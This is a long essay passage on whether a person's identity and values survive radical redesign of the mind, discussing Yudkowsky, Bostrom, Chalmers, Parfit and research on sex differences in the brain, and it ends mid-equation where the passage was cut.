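# Preserving values and identity through radical self-modification

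## What it means to leave the human design space and remain oneself

Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to the mechanisms by which it thinks, feels or chooses. It is radical when it rebuilds the mind into a design unlike any human one. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because a person who learns Finnish or the violin gains memories and skills while her mind's architecture (its parts and how they connect) stays much the same. Philosophers of personal identity and theorists of artificial intelligence have both asked whether the same individual still exists after a change of architecture, and whether the resulting mind still pursues what the original one cared about.

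A woman who can edit her own brain might want an emotion that no human has felt. A character in Greg Bear's science fiction novel *Eon* lists several such emotions, including a true reverse of pain, a feeling that "warns" of healing and growth as pain warns of injury. *Changing Emotions*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), starts from that passage. Nothing in the woman's brain now produces this reverse of pain, so she would have to add new circuits and connect them to the ones that already handle attention, memory and desire. Before she begins, she wants to know whether the person who wakes up will be her, and whether that person will still care about finishing her book and looking after her brother.

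The woman with the brain editor cannot settle either point by imagining the result. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) compares people who think about new emotions to children who hear about romantic love but lack the equipment to see why adults make so much fuss about it. In *The Transformative Experience*, the metaphysician L. A. Paul describes a person whose friends have become vampires and recommend it. They praise their new senses but say that nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. As Villiger summarizes Paul's view in *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and radically shifts their point of view. The shift is the harder problem for the woman with the brain editor, because if she is pleased with the result, her pleasure comes from the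 mind she has just altered.

### The space of possible minds

Mind design space is the set of all possible mind architectures. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the idea to Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) maps this space and places all humans in one tiny dot. Humans are so close together because a sexually reproducing species cannot vary much in its basic design, since the genes of any two parents have to build a working brain together. Around the dot is a region of transhuman minds, which may be far more intelligent than ours but which we would still recognize as people in some sense. A wider region contains the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the map contains minds too strange to belong even there.

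Yudkowsky meant the map as a warning against generalizing. He argued that any claim about all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has equally many chances to be true. So the claim that a mind with the reverse of pain exists somewhere in the space is a weak one. It doesn't establish that a path leads there from the human dot, or that a person could follow it and remain the same person.

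The map also has no scale for measuring how much two minds differ. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a human does from a petunia, since humans and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years. Phil Goetz, a reader, agreed that the space is very large but objected that shared building blocks are little evidence of how alike the finished structures are. He has a point, so "far from human" remains a loose phrase. The human design space is easier to define. It is the region that human brains occupy, and a mind leaves it when it has parts or connections that no human brain has had.

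Three years before Yudkowsky's map, *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) included a diagram titled "The Space of Possible Modes of Being". The diagram, which is not to scale, marks the regions accessible to animals, humans, transhumans (his word for moderately enhanced people) and posthumans. By a mode of being, Bostrom means a set of capacities and other general features of a life, so his diagram covers ways of living, while Yudkowsky's covers machinery. Bostrom counts as posthuman anyone who greatly exceeds the present human maximum in healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion. A woman still vigorous at 500 would qualify even if her brain kept its ordinary human plan. The woman with the new emotion would be slightly outside the human design space even if she died at eighty.

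Bostrom bases his argument that the human region is small on a comparison with chimpanzees, who lack the cognitive means to understand human ambitions or philosophy. He suggests that we lack the brainpower for posthuman thoughts, much as we lack the brainpower to visualize a 200-dimensional sphere, though he does not suppose they are logically beyond us. The senses are a simpler example. Some animals have sonar or detect magnetic fields, and he sees no fundamental block to giving people a sense for infrared light or radio signals. But he cautions that some modes of being may be possible and still not be possible *for us*, because any being of that kind would differ too much from us to be one of us.

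### Identity, continuity and values

That caution concerns numerical identity, which means being the same individual over time. In everyday speech, people say that a man is "not the same person" since his accident when they mean that his character has changed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains, this remark presupposes numerical identity, since the man who changed must be the one who existed before the accident. Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of mental stages, each of which inherits much of its memory, belief and character from the one before. Value preservation means that the later mind pursues what the earlier mind cared about.

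In ordinary life these tend to go together, but each can occur without the others. A man who converts to a religion in middle age may turn against much of what he used to work for, but nobody concludes that he has died. His identity survives the change in his values. Values can also be preserved without identity. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin shares all his values, but Chalmers observes that if someone killed the twin, he himself would live on.

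Continuity and shared values can occur without each other just as easily. A revolutionary student can gradually become a conservative judge over forty years and end up with few of the student's aims. A stranger may arrive at the student's convictions independently, with no link of memory or intention to the student.

Continuity and identity are harder to distinguish, because most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century explain identity through some psychological relation. The standard counterexample to equating them is fission. Surgeons transplant the two halves of one person's cerebrum into two empty heads, and both patients wake up with her character and memories, so each is psychologically continuous with her. If she were identical with both, they would have to be identical with each other, but they are plainly two people. The more common solution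 is to add the condition that a later person is you only if she is continuous with you and nobody else is.

If we are biological organisms, as some philosophers think, a person can persist without psychological continuity. On this view each of us was once a fetus, even though no adult has any psychological link to a twelve-week fetus. This is a minority view. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers reports, 17 percent accepted or leaned toward a biological view of identity and 34 percent toward a psychological one. For the woman with the brain editor, the biological view makes one question easy, since she survives any edit that leaves the organism alive and intact, but it doesn't help her with the other.

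Bostrom's treatment of identity shows how closely the question of whether a person survives is tied to the question of whether her values do. He imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, whose body and mind gradually turn into those of the composer Joseph Haydn. Even if Haydn's life is better by Bloggs's own standards, Bloggs may not benefit, because he would lose his memories, goals, skills and personality and might cease to exist. Someone who adds a capacity need not lose any of these. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest when changes add new capacities without sacrificing old ones, happen gradually, follow the subject's own free choices, and preserve her memories and many of her basic desires. The last condition makes the survival of values part of the evidence for the survival of the person, so a reader who accepts it must treat a wholesale change of goals as a question about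 identity as well as values.

### Connectedness and continuity

Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a future being is connected with you if her mental states are as they are in large part because of yours today. Psychological continuity requires only a chain of such connections, so its two ends need not be directly linked.

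An old example shows why the difference between connectedness and continuity matters. A student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her career in law, but nothing of her youth. Direct memory connects the student to the lawyer and the lawyer to the old woman, but not the student to the old woman, so connectedness is not transitive. Identity is transitive, because if the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, then the student is the old woman. Continuity is transitive too, because it consists of chains of connections, and two chains that share a link make one longer chain.

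A person can remain strongly connected to herself from each year to the next and still end up with almost nothing directly in common with the person she was at the start. Suppose she keeps 95 percent of her links each year, loses the rest at random, and never regains a lost link. Suppose also that "strongly connected" means at least half the links remain. Each year is then strongly connected to the next, but only about 51 percent of the original links remain after 13 years, about 49 percent after 14, and less than 8 percent after 50. If values erode at a similar rate, an unbroken chain of strong connections will not protect them either.

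In *Personal Identity* (1971), Derek Parfit denied that identity itself is what matters in survival. His reason was that identity is all-or-nothing and one-to-one, while most of the relations that matter to people in survival come in degrees.

The philosopher Walter Glannon used connectedness to argue against very long lives. He held that a person's concern for her own future depends on memories and intentions that reach across it, and that these could not span 200 years or so. Bostrom answers that people can already form projects lasting centuries, that old people often remember early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove much of the difficulty. He adds that adults do not remember what it was like to be a small child, and small children make no plans for the coming decades, so Glannon's reasoning would make it undesirable for a child to grow up. This last reply is Bostrom's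 best, and it shows that weak connections need not make a future worthless. It carries less weight for a change of architecture, because nobody has yet grown into a mind of a new design, while billions of children have grown into adults.

### Copying a mind and changing its design

Discussions of radical change often include uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Chalmers describes several methods. In one, technicians freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the record into a simulation. In another, tiny devices learn to simulate individual neurons and then replace them one at a time. If every computational element duplicates the input-output behavior of the corresponding part of the brain, the result is what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph, a system with the same causal organization in a different material.

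A perfect upload of the woman would therefore have her architecture. It would respond to everything as she would, so it would act on her values and be no more able than she is to feel the reverse of pain. Yudkowsky calls uploading an informationally trivial change, unlike the remapping a brain would need just to operate a body of the other sex.

The possibility of copying makes it hard to say whether a person survives uploading. Suppose Dave's brain is scanned and left unharmed, so that there are now a BioDave and a DigiDave. Most people would say that Dave is BioDave. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. Professional opinion is divided on the closely related case of teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In the 2009 survey, 38 percent leaned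 toward calling this survival and 31 percent toward death.

The woman who edits her living brain in place doesn't face this puzzle, because there is one body throughout and no rival claimant. Her doubt comes from the difference between her old mind and her new one. Someone could accept every argument for uploading and still think that redesign would be the end of her, or refuse to be uploaded but happily grow a new sense. In practice, uploading and redesign might happen together, since software would probably be easier to edit than tissue, but Chalmers treats enhancement to "a wholly different cognitive architecture" as a separate question.

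### The main answers

Yudkowsky posed the question in this form in January 2009. He first considered a man who wants to become a woman in brain as well as body, and concluded that the man could stay himself only with a kind of brain no human has had. He then asked, "What if you wanted to move outside the human space entirely?" He thought a person who changes gradually needs intermediate stages that work. She could rely on an AI built to chart a safe path, or plunge ahead herself and hope to outgrow her problems, but in his view neither would be easy. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that she survives if the overhaul proceeds one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. Other philosophers hold that a large enough change ends the person however slowly it comes. Those who follow Parfit in giving identity little weight can ask instead whether what she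 cares about will continue. Some theorists of self-modifying agents expect an agent with explicit goals to protect them through any redesign, because changing them would count as a loss by its present goals. One of Yudkowsky's readers advised, "Just decide that it's still you," thinking that no fact could settle the matter.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) describes a conflict between the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman and the usual reason for thinking it possible. The first assumes that one's own survival matters, which makes sense only on the intuitive view of identity. The second assumes that a person is just a psychological or physical pattern, and on that revisionary view, according to Parfit, survival loses its special importance. The dilemma is most serious for someone who wants the change for the sake of her own future. Bostrom notes that people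 also value things besides themselves, and that some might accept the loss of their identity if the parts of themselves they valued most went on to flourish. A woman with that attitude can leave the first of her two questions open, but she then needs a firm answer to the second.

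## The case that only a designed path preserves the person

The woman with the brain editor could start small, enlarging one region and seeing how she felt before going on to the next. Yudkowsky argued in two essays published in January 2009 that this plan would probably go wrong. One explains why a brain is hard to upgrade at all, and the other, *Changing Emotions*, discusses what a large upgrade would do to the person. Together they make a case that for her to survive, somebody must plan the whole route beforehand, including each mind she would have along the way.

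### Why brain parts are hard to change one at a time

Yudkowsky argues that natural selection makes brains robust only against problems that ancestors actually faced, so selection on billions of hominid brains does not show that the human brain can tolerate a good deal of tinkering. Our ancestors' brains lost single neurons all the time, and ours cope with that easily, but no ancestor had a frontal cortex that suddenly doubled in size while everything else stayed the same. Each part of the brain evolved in an environment that included all the other parts, and it may stop working properly when they change.

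His example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of adult strangers. They often speak early, in complex sentences with a large vocabulary, yet some never learn basic arithmetic. The back of their cerebral cortex is smaller than usual, while their frontal lobes are about normal in size. In *The Symbolic Species*, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the frontal lobes are therefore too large relative to the rest, and that their signals override others more often than they should. If those signals direct attention to people and words, the child will attend to them and to little else. On this account, a change in the brain's proportions has altered what the child cares about without adding anything new to the brain.

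The frontal cortex also grew relative to the rest of the brain as humans evolved from apelike ancestors. A woman who enlarged hers in the hope of taking that progress further would change the same ratio that Deacon thinks is abnormal in Williams syndrome. She might become much friendlier than she intended.

Williams syndrome illustrates how a shift in balance could change a person's concerns, but it doesn't prove that this happens. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people with the syndrome become good talkers because talking is one of the few things they can practice, much as people without arms become skillful with their feet. Yudkowsky replied that practice would not explain a child's lack of fear, and the reader agreed. Another reader argued that the verbal gift is smaller than it first appears, because people with the syndrome make certain grammatical errors and learn new languages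 no faster than anyone else. The missing genes may also affect the brain in ways unrelated to its proportions.

Yudkowsky also asks whether, if the first change goes well, the second and third will too, and whether the sixth will reveal that the earlier ones used up all the brain's tolerance. Later changes are riskier even without such a limit. If each change has a 5 percent chance of failing by itself and a 5 percent chance of clashing with each change before it, the first fails 5 percent of the time. The sixth can fail by itself or clash with any of the previous five, so it fails about 26 percent of the time. The chance that all six succeed is about 34 percent.

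The obvious remedy is to adjust the neighboring parts as well. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that upgrades one thing while it tweaks five others that depend on it and twenty more that depend on those. Nobody is likely to find twenty-six coordinated changes by trial and error, so the process needs a designer. He also wanted the AI to go gradually, because he thought that making someone a hundred times as smart in one step would amount to replacing her with somebody else. He gave an unaided person some chance of succeeding by trial and error, though he expected a race against madness, some of which might take a while to show. The claim that *only* a designed path will do is therefore a little stronger than his own.

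One reader objected that evolution favors modular designs, which is why surgeons can transplant a kidney although no ancestor ever received one. This is a fair point about kidneys, which surgeons can connect with a few vessels, but brain regions exchange signals over an enormous number of fibers. Emotions would be especially hard to replace cleanly, because an emotion influences attention, memory and desire all at once. Another reader cited the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who counts robustness among the fundamental characteristics of living systems. But the same reader noticed that a system that resists accidental disturbances will also resist deliberate ones, so the woman's brain might compensate for the edit and leave her much as she was.

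### Why evolution has not already made the change

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed testing any supposed enhancement by asking why humans have not already evolved it. One example is a drug that raises the level of acetylcholine, a chemical that helps the brain form memories. If more acetylcholine improved memory without drawbacks, it would be odd that the brain doesn't already make more. Perhaps the extra memories crowd out others, or perhaps the brain is better off forgetting some things.

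There is sometimes a good explanation for why evolution hasn't already produced an enhancement. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and 60 percent in newborns. For ancestors who were often short of food, a brain that used more energy could easily have been a disadvantage, and a larger one might not have fitted through the birth canal. People in rich countries now have plenty to eat, and obstetricians can perform cesarean sections, so an enhancement that uses more calories or needs a bigger skull may be worth having today. The case for a drug that cuts the need for sleep is weaker. Sleep does more than save energy, and its other functions aren't fully understood, so nobody knows what people would lose by taking the drug.

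Another good answer is that evolution selects for reproduction, and people want other things. Several of Yudkowsky's readers made this point against him, along with the one about scarce food. They said selection favored whatever produced the most children in a hunter-gatherer band, so its failure to produce a happier or cleverer brain is weak evidence that such a brain is impossible. They were right, and Bostrom and Sandberg's test allows for this. But these answers only explain why a better brain might be possible. They don't make the present brain any easier to rewire. Bostrom and Sandberg compare pursuing new goals to converting a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain, which even a mediocre technician could do. That job is easy partly because nobody needs the car to drive afterward, whereas the woman needs nearly everything in her brain to keep working.

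Evolution may also have been unable to reach a better design. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the human appendix as a possible example. Our ancestors might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection could not gradually eliminate it. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once. Similarly, a genetic engineer can work backward from a goal to the changes it requires and make them all together.

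That solution doesn't help somebody who wants to survive the procedure. Skipping the half-sized appendix does no harm because nobody's identity depends on it. Skipping the bad stages for a mind means changing it all at once, with no working mind in between, and Yudkowsky thinks that a large enough one-shot change replaces the person. So the woman has to live through the intermediate stages. If evolution never got past those stages, that may be because the minds in them work badly.

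### Turning a male brain into a female one

*Changing Emotions* works through the example of a man who wants to become a woman in mind as well as body. Yudkowsky chose it after someone on a mailing list talked about making a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself, as though only one trait would have to change. The thought experiment is about rebuilding a brain with technology that nobody has. It does not describe gender transition, in which people change their bodies, hormones or social lives, often to fit a sense of themselves that they already have. One transgender reader agreed with Yudkowsky that minds are hard to alter, and said that was why they had changed their body instead.

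Suppose first that the man wants a female body for a week but wants to keep his own mind. Technicians would still have to redraw the maps of the body in his sensory and motor cortex and rework his reflexes and movement skills. If he has mastered a martial art, he will lose that mastery, because it fits his old body. He could practice for another year, or an AI could convert his skill into what it would have been in the new body. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this much change, made all at once, would already disrupt the man's identity, and he could not think of an experiment to settle it. The number of affected neurons can't be the deciding factor, because billions of cells in the visual cortex change their activity whenever someone's eyes close in a sneeze. He compared the change in information to a night's sleep with dreams that the sleeper forgets.

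So far only the man's body has changed. His attractions and habits of thought are the same. To change those too, he needs a target, and it is hard to say what the female version of him would be. A twin sister would have been a different person, and so would a daughter his parents might have had in his place. Replacing his Y chromosome with an X would not turn him into a female version of himself, because his neurons have already grown into their pattern. Yudkowsky expected the result to be a muddled cross between two kinds of brain at best, and a fatal seizure at worst.

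The technicians would therefore have to rearrange billions of neurons and trillions of connections directly. They would also have to change what he has learned, since he has spent his life learning to operate his current brain. He may know that his temper cools if he goes for a walk, but this may not work in a brain whose anger rises and fades at a different pace. Yudkowsky compares him to a judo expert who has mastered only one kind of body.

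Yudkowsky doubts that he would call the woman who woke up "me" if all this happened overnight. If it happened gradually, somebody would have to design each intermediate stage to work as a mind. He argues that evolution produced working male and female brains but never had to make a brain work halfway through a conversion. The technicians might have to redesign more of the brain just to keep the man's mind working until the conversion was complete.

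### Memories recorded for other circuits

Suppose they succeed, and the new woman remembers an evening when, as a man, she was strongly attracted to someone. Yudkowsky describes a memory as a recorded pattern of activity for particular circuits, and those circuits no longer exist in their old form. She may find the memory alien, or feel horror at the person she used to be. The technicians could rewrite it to suit her new brain, but if they rewrote all her memories, it would be hard to say whose life she was remembering.

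Yudkowsky's remedy is for the technicians to leave the man's circuits in place and add female ones, in a dual architecture that could run in either mode and switch between them in real time. An archivist does something similar when she keeps a copy of a 1980s word processor to open old files, because converting them to a modern format would garble some of the content. When the woman recalled that evening, the old circuits would supply the feelings he had, and she could understand him from the inside while remaining a woman.

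No human brain has such a plan, so the man has left the human design space. He only wanted to change from one ordinary kind of human brain to another, but doing that directly would replace him with somebody else, so to survive the change he has to become a kind of mind that has never existed. He also can't go back to an ordinary brain afterward, because as a man again he would need the female circuits to make sense of his memories of being a woman. This assumes that he would want to return, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why the man's earlier wish to do so should bind the woman he has become.

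The remedy assumes that a person must be able to remember her past with something like the original feelings. If knowing what had happened were enough, she would need only one set of emotional circuits. A second set, wired into the first, would be a very large addition to her brain, and Yudkowsky's argument about parts that evolved together suggests it would cause trouble. The two sets might compete for attention, or a strong memory might return her to the old mode when she did not want it. Someone who accepts both of his essays should expect survival to require harder engineering than replacement would.

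### A long journey to a known place

Yudkowsky thought his example was close to the worst case in one way, because the target is fixed and nobody chose it for being easy to reach from a male brain. Reaching it requires many coordinated changes to brain areas that are already in use. He thought it was close to the best case in another way, because women's minds are known to be coherent, and the newcomer would enter a society that already has a place for her and plenty of people to talk to.

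A woman who adds the reverse of pain is in nearly the opposite position. She can choose a version of the feeling that suits her brain and leave most of her existing circuits alone. Her old memories would still run on the circuits that recorded them, so she would have little need for a dual architecture. But nobody has ever had this emotion. Yudkowsky wrote that adding one emotion might be a lot easier than changing sex, and that entering uncharted territory might be a lot harder, and he followed each remark with "Maybe."

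He had good reason to hesitate. If Deacon is right about Williams syndrome, a signal that is too strong can upset a mind even when the part that sends it is healthy. Suppose the reverse of pain comes out slightly too strong. The woman begins to look forward to recovering from injuries, and eventually she begins to arrange small ones. Her technicians have nobody to compare her with to learn what strength is normal, and by the time the mistake shows, she may not regard it as a mistake. Yudkowsky counts emotions among the most dangerous things to alter because a person may not want to change back after a bad change. He thought random changes to emotion would make things worse on average, so there must be criteria separating good changes from bad, but he did not say what they were.

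### Whether there are two designs to move between

Becoming a woman would require extensive changes to the man's brain only if male and female brains are two distinct designs. A transgender woman who read the essay objected that Yudkowsky had assumed gendered behavior is fixed in the brain at birth. He answered that experiments had settled the existence of sex differences, and that if brains had no sex, people whose bodies did not match their gender could simply construct one that did. At most, this reply shows that many brains have some features typical of one sex, but his example assumes that each sex has a consistent brain design of its own.

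Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015), in *Sex beyond the genitalia*, looked for such consistency in more than 1,400 brain scans. In their first sample, of 169 women and 112 men, they picked out the ten regions of gray matter that differed most between the sexes. For each region, they defined a "male end," where the most extreme third of the men fell, and a "female end," where the most extreme third of the women fell. Only 6 percent of the brains were consistent across all ten regions, and more than half of those were consistently in the middle. In 35 percent, at least one region was at the male end and another at the female end. In other samples and with other kinds of scan, the share of mixed brains ranged from 23 to 53 percent, while the share of consistent brains never exceeded about a tenth. Joel and colleagues concluded that most brains are mosaics and that brains do not fall into two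 classes.

Their standard of consistency is strict, since a single region out of ten is enough to disqualify a brain. The psychologist Del Giudice (2021) objected that consistency is a matter of degree. Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females*, built a statistical model from 1,166 scans and tested it on 400 others. It identified the person's sex correctly 93 percent of the time, or 70 percent after they removed the influence of head size. They saw no conflict with the mosaic finding. Features can distinguish two groups in combination even when no single feature does so reliably, as with cats and dogs.

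Ryali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning models reveal replicable, generalizable, and behaviorally relevant sex differences*, used a deep neural network to classify brain activity recordings from about 1,500 adults aged 20 to 35 by sex, with more than 90 percent accuracy in cross-validation. Some of the features important to the classification had effect sizes above 1.5, meaning that the averages for men and women were more than 1.5 standard deviations apart. The largest difference in the first sample of Joel and colleagues was 0.84. According to Stanford Medicine (2024), the researchers' own institution, one of their models predicted cognitive performance in men but not in women, and another did the reverse.

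Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, replied that the network misclassified 18 percent of people in data from outside its original sample. They also objected that Ryali and colleagues had not examined total brain volume, which is larger in men on average and affects many other measurements, including measurements of brain activity.

Newer results partly support both sides. Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026), in *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, studied 978 young adults who did seven tasks in a scanner. They could predict a person's sex with 88 percent accuracy from brain activity and 86 percent from the volumes of brain regions, but only 65 percent from those volumes after adjusting for total volume. They then scored how typical each person was of their sex on each kind of measurement. Scores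 for activity, anatomy and behavior were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.07. A woman whose brain activity was highly typical of women was about as likely as other women to have typical anatomy or behavior. Fewer than a tenth of the participants matched their sex on all 16 sets of measurements.

These findings are compatible because sorting brains by sex is much easier than converting one into the other. A listener can quickly tell a Scottish speaker from an Irish one, though both have the same organs of speech and nearly the same grammar. A classifier can likewise add up many small differences, and its success doesn't show that a man's brain would need a complete redesign to become a woman's. Yudkowsky's reason for placing all humans in one tiny dot in the space of possible minds also counts against men and women having separate brain designs, since most of the parents' genes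 have to work in both sons and daughters.

The mosaic finding makes the man's journey look shorter, because women's brains vary a great deal and he could choose the kind nearest to his own. One reader made a similar point by distinguishing becoming a woman from becoming a *typical* woman. Another, a bisexual man who had dated both men and women, thought the sexes were not that different and found it harder to imagine himself as a jock or a committed social conservative than as a woman. Many people have mixed brains, which is also evidence that minds between the two supposed designs can work. But those people grew up with their brains and never had to change from one kind to another, and the volume of a region reveals little about its wiring.

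None of this helps a woman who wants the reverse of pain, because no mixture of existing human features would include it. The research weakens Yudkowsky's example much more than it weakens his argument about changing the parts of a brain.

### Whether the brain would adapt by itself

Some readers thought the second set of circuits was unnecessary. One suggested that if the man just got a female body and female hormones, his brain might adapt through its ordinary plasticity, and the result might be close enough to what he had wanted.

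A few readers had been through related changes. The transgender reader who had changed body instead of mind began taking hormones in early winter. By late spring, this reader had to relearn how to run, and at first had to concentrate to avoid falling. The reader's sense of their body took about a year to catch up with the physical changes. Once it did, they could no longer remember how their old body had felt. Some old memories lost that detail but were otherwise intact. Another reader found that hormones changed how everything smelled and which foods tasted good, and that many small changes added up to being almost a completely different person. A third, who had lived for a time without testosterone after an elective castration, did not feel like a different person at all. These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment on an essay about identity, and they support different conclusions.

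The runner's account supports part of what Yudkowsky said. The runner had to relearn skills, and some memories lost a detail when the map behind it changed. But nobody designed the stages in between, and the runner managed without a second set of circuits. Most people would accept losing those details.

Memories of emotion may survive a change in much the same way. One reader remembered being disgusted by things that no longer disgusted them, and thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating when he said the man would need extra circuits to avoid throwing up at his own past. Many adults can recall being terrified of the dark without feeling the terror. Yudkowsky could answer that these people still have the circuits for disgust and fear, and know what the old feeling was like because other things still cause it. If a redesign removed a whole kind of feeling, the person would have nothing to compare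 the memory with. On that view, adaptation can replace the dual architecture only while the new mind keeps most of the old one's emotional circuits.

Another reader proposed relying on adaptation from the start, by enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, giving the brain a few years to get used to it, and then enlarging it again. Waiting would have helped the runner, but it would not bring the brain back within the range in which its parts evolved, and each new enlargement would take it further outside that range.

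## The case that small enough steps preserve the person

Suppose the woman's brain keeps working after every change the technicians make. She could still ask whether the person with that brain is her. Gradualists think so, provided each change is small enough. She has already survived many small changes, such as losing a few neurons overnight or forgetting an old phone number. If she also survives every step of the redesign, she is still there after the last one.

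### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

Chalmers gives this reasoning a precise form. Surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that responds to every signal just as the old tissue did. A month later they replace another 1 percent, and after 100 months no tissue is left. Let Dave(0) be the original man and Dave(n) the patient after n months. The argument has two premises:

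1. For every n below 100, Dave(n+1) is the same person as Dave(n).
2. If that is so, Dave(100) is the same person as Dave(0).

The second premise only applies the transitivity of identity 100 times, so a critic has to reject the first premise and say that some month's surgery ended Dave's life. But the surgeons could have divided that month's work into smaller operations, down to replacing one neuron at a time. The critic would then have to say that replacing one neuron killed Dave. If that can happen, the everyday death of neurons might be killing people without anyone noticing.

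Dave also needs to stay conscious, and Chalmers considers two ways he might not. His consciousness might vanish all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would take him from a full mental life to none. Or it might fade. Halfway through, Dave might see only in black and white but sincerely believe that nothing had changed. He would still praise the colors of sunsets, because the new circuits produce the same behavior as the old tissue. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that Dave's consciousness would probably stay intact, though philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological would disagree.

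If Dave stays awake, his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, so there is a single stream of consciousness from the first operation to the last. Chalmers considers such a stream an extremely strong reason to say that the original person has survived.

A critic could still say that survival comes in degrees. Each Dave would mostly survive as the next one but less so as later ones, so the surgeons would be killing him slowly. Chalmers sees no clear reason to accept this, and points out that our brains replace their matter over the years anyway. His reply is convincing for Dave, who still has all his memories and cares about the same things in the hundredth month.

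### Whether speed matters

If Dave can survive a conversion that takes years, it is hard to see why he could not survive one that takes hours or minutes. In the extreme case, the surgeons replace his whole brain in an instant. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading but unsure about instant uploading. He notes that the intermediate stages may be what preserves identity. Similarly, a ship whose owners replace its planks over many years is still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one.

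In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber explains why speed could matter. An object persists partly because its earlier states cause its later ones, which philosophers call immanent causation. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and somebody reassembled the dust in the same arrangement, the result would be a replica, because the old statue would not have caused the new one in the right way. A new part needs some time to become established in an object before it counts as the object's own contribution to what happens next.

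Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If somebody replaces one part per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment, and established parts make 97 percent of the causal contribution to the next state. That share falls to 85 percent at five replacements per unit, 70 percent at ten, and zero if somebody replaces everything at once. Weber suggests that identity may survive in full when the share is above some threshold, with unclear cases below it.

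The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would take to become an established part of a brain. But the model gives gradualists a better reason to go slowly than a vague feeling that fast changes are worse. It also suggests that the woman should wait after each edit until the new circuit is taking part in the brain's normal activity.

Goldwater rejects uploading in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, arguing that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, which could have many instances just as a book has many copies. Goldwater concludes that Chalmers's defense of uploading fails. This objection concerns transferring a mind to a computer, so it has less force against changing a single brain in place.

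### What carries over to a new design

Chalmers's conclusion about Dave rests on exact duplication, since Dave keeps his old design. The woman wants a new design, so when Chalmers extends his conclusion to cases like hers, he must rely instead on the condition of "reasonable psychological continuity" between stages.

Much of the argument carries over to her. Identity is just as transitive for her as for him. She could stay awake while the technicians connected the circuits for the reverse of pain, so she too could have a single stream of consciousness. And if they worked slowly, her existing brain would cause most of what happened next.

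The argument against fading applies less well here. It would be bizarre for Dave to lose his color vision and go on talking as before, but the technicians intend to change how the woman thinks and talks. She might lose some kind of experience and correctly report the loss. Chalmers also expects that gradual uploading would persuade most doubters, because their friends and relatives would act the same afterward, but the woman's relatives might find her very different. Most importantly, she may have little in common with her original self by the hundredth step, which makes it more plausible that she has survived only to a degree.

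She can reduce this problem by adding to her mind without changing what is already there. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), by the transhumanist philosopher Max More, distinguishes augmentative changes, which keep at least some of an existing attribute while adding to it or altering it, from deteriorative ones, which take something away without compensation. More measures connectedness by how many of the earlier person's characteristics the later person still has, regardless of how many new ones the later person has gained. By this measure, the woman could double the size of her mind without becoming less connected to her old self.

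Few changes are purely additive, though. More gives the example of a synthetic visual system that can see infrared light but has worse night vision than the eyes it replaced. Some additions also displace existing traits, as when a person has to give up her anger to become serene. More thinks that a drastic and abrupt improvement may replace the person with someone else, and that being welcome does not make it safer than a decline.

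### Growth that a mind can follow

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to make the idea of gradual change more precise in *When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?* (2012). He was concerned with imperfect uploads, and with minds that might grow so fast after uploading that they no longer counted as continuations of their earlier selves. He sketched an answer using probability theory and category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the mappings between them. He argued that if a mind's growth is approximately smooth, it will have continuity of self and will roughly comprehend its own change as it happens. He offered this as a direction for research and did not claim to have a practical test.

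Ordinary calculus gives a cruder picture than Goertzel's mathematics, but it shows why smoothness might help a mind to understand where it is going. Let M(t) be the state of a mind at time t, and suppose that we can measure how far apart two states are. Growth is gradual if the mind never changes faster than some fixed speed L, so that the distance between M(t) and M(t+h) is at most L × h. It is smooth if the speed and direction of change also alter slowly, at a rate of at most K. The mind can then predict its own future by assuming that it will continue on its present course:

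M(t+h) ≈ M(t) + h × M′(t)

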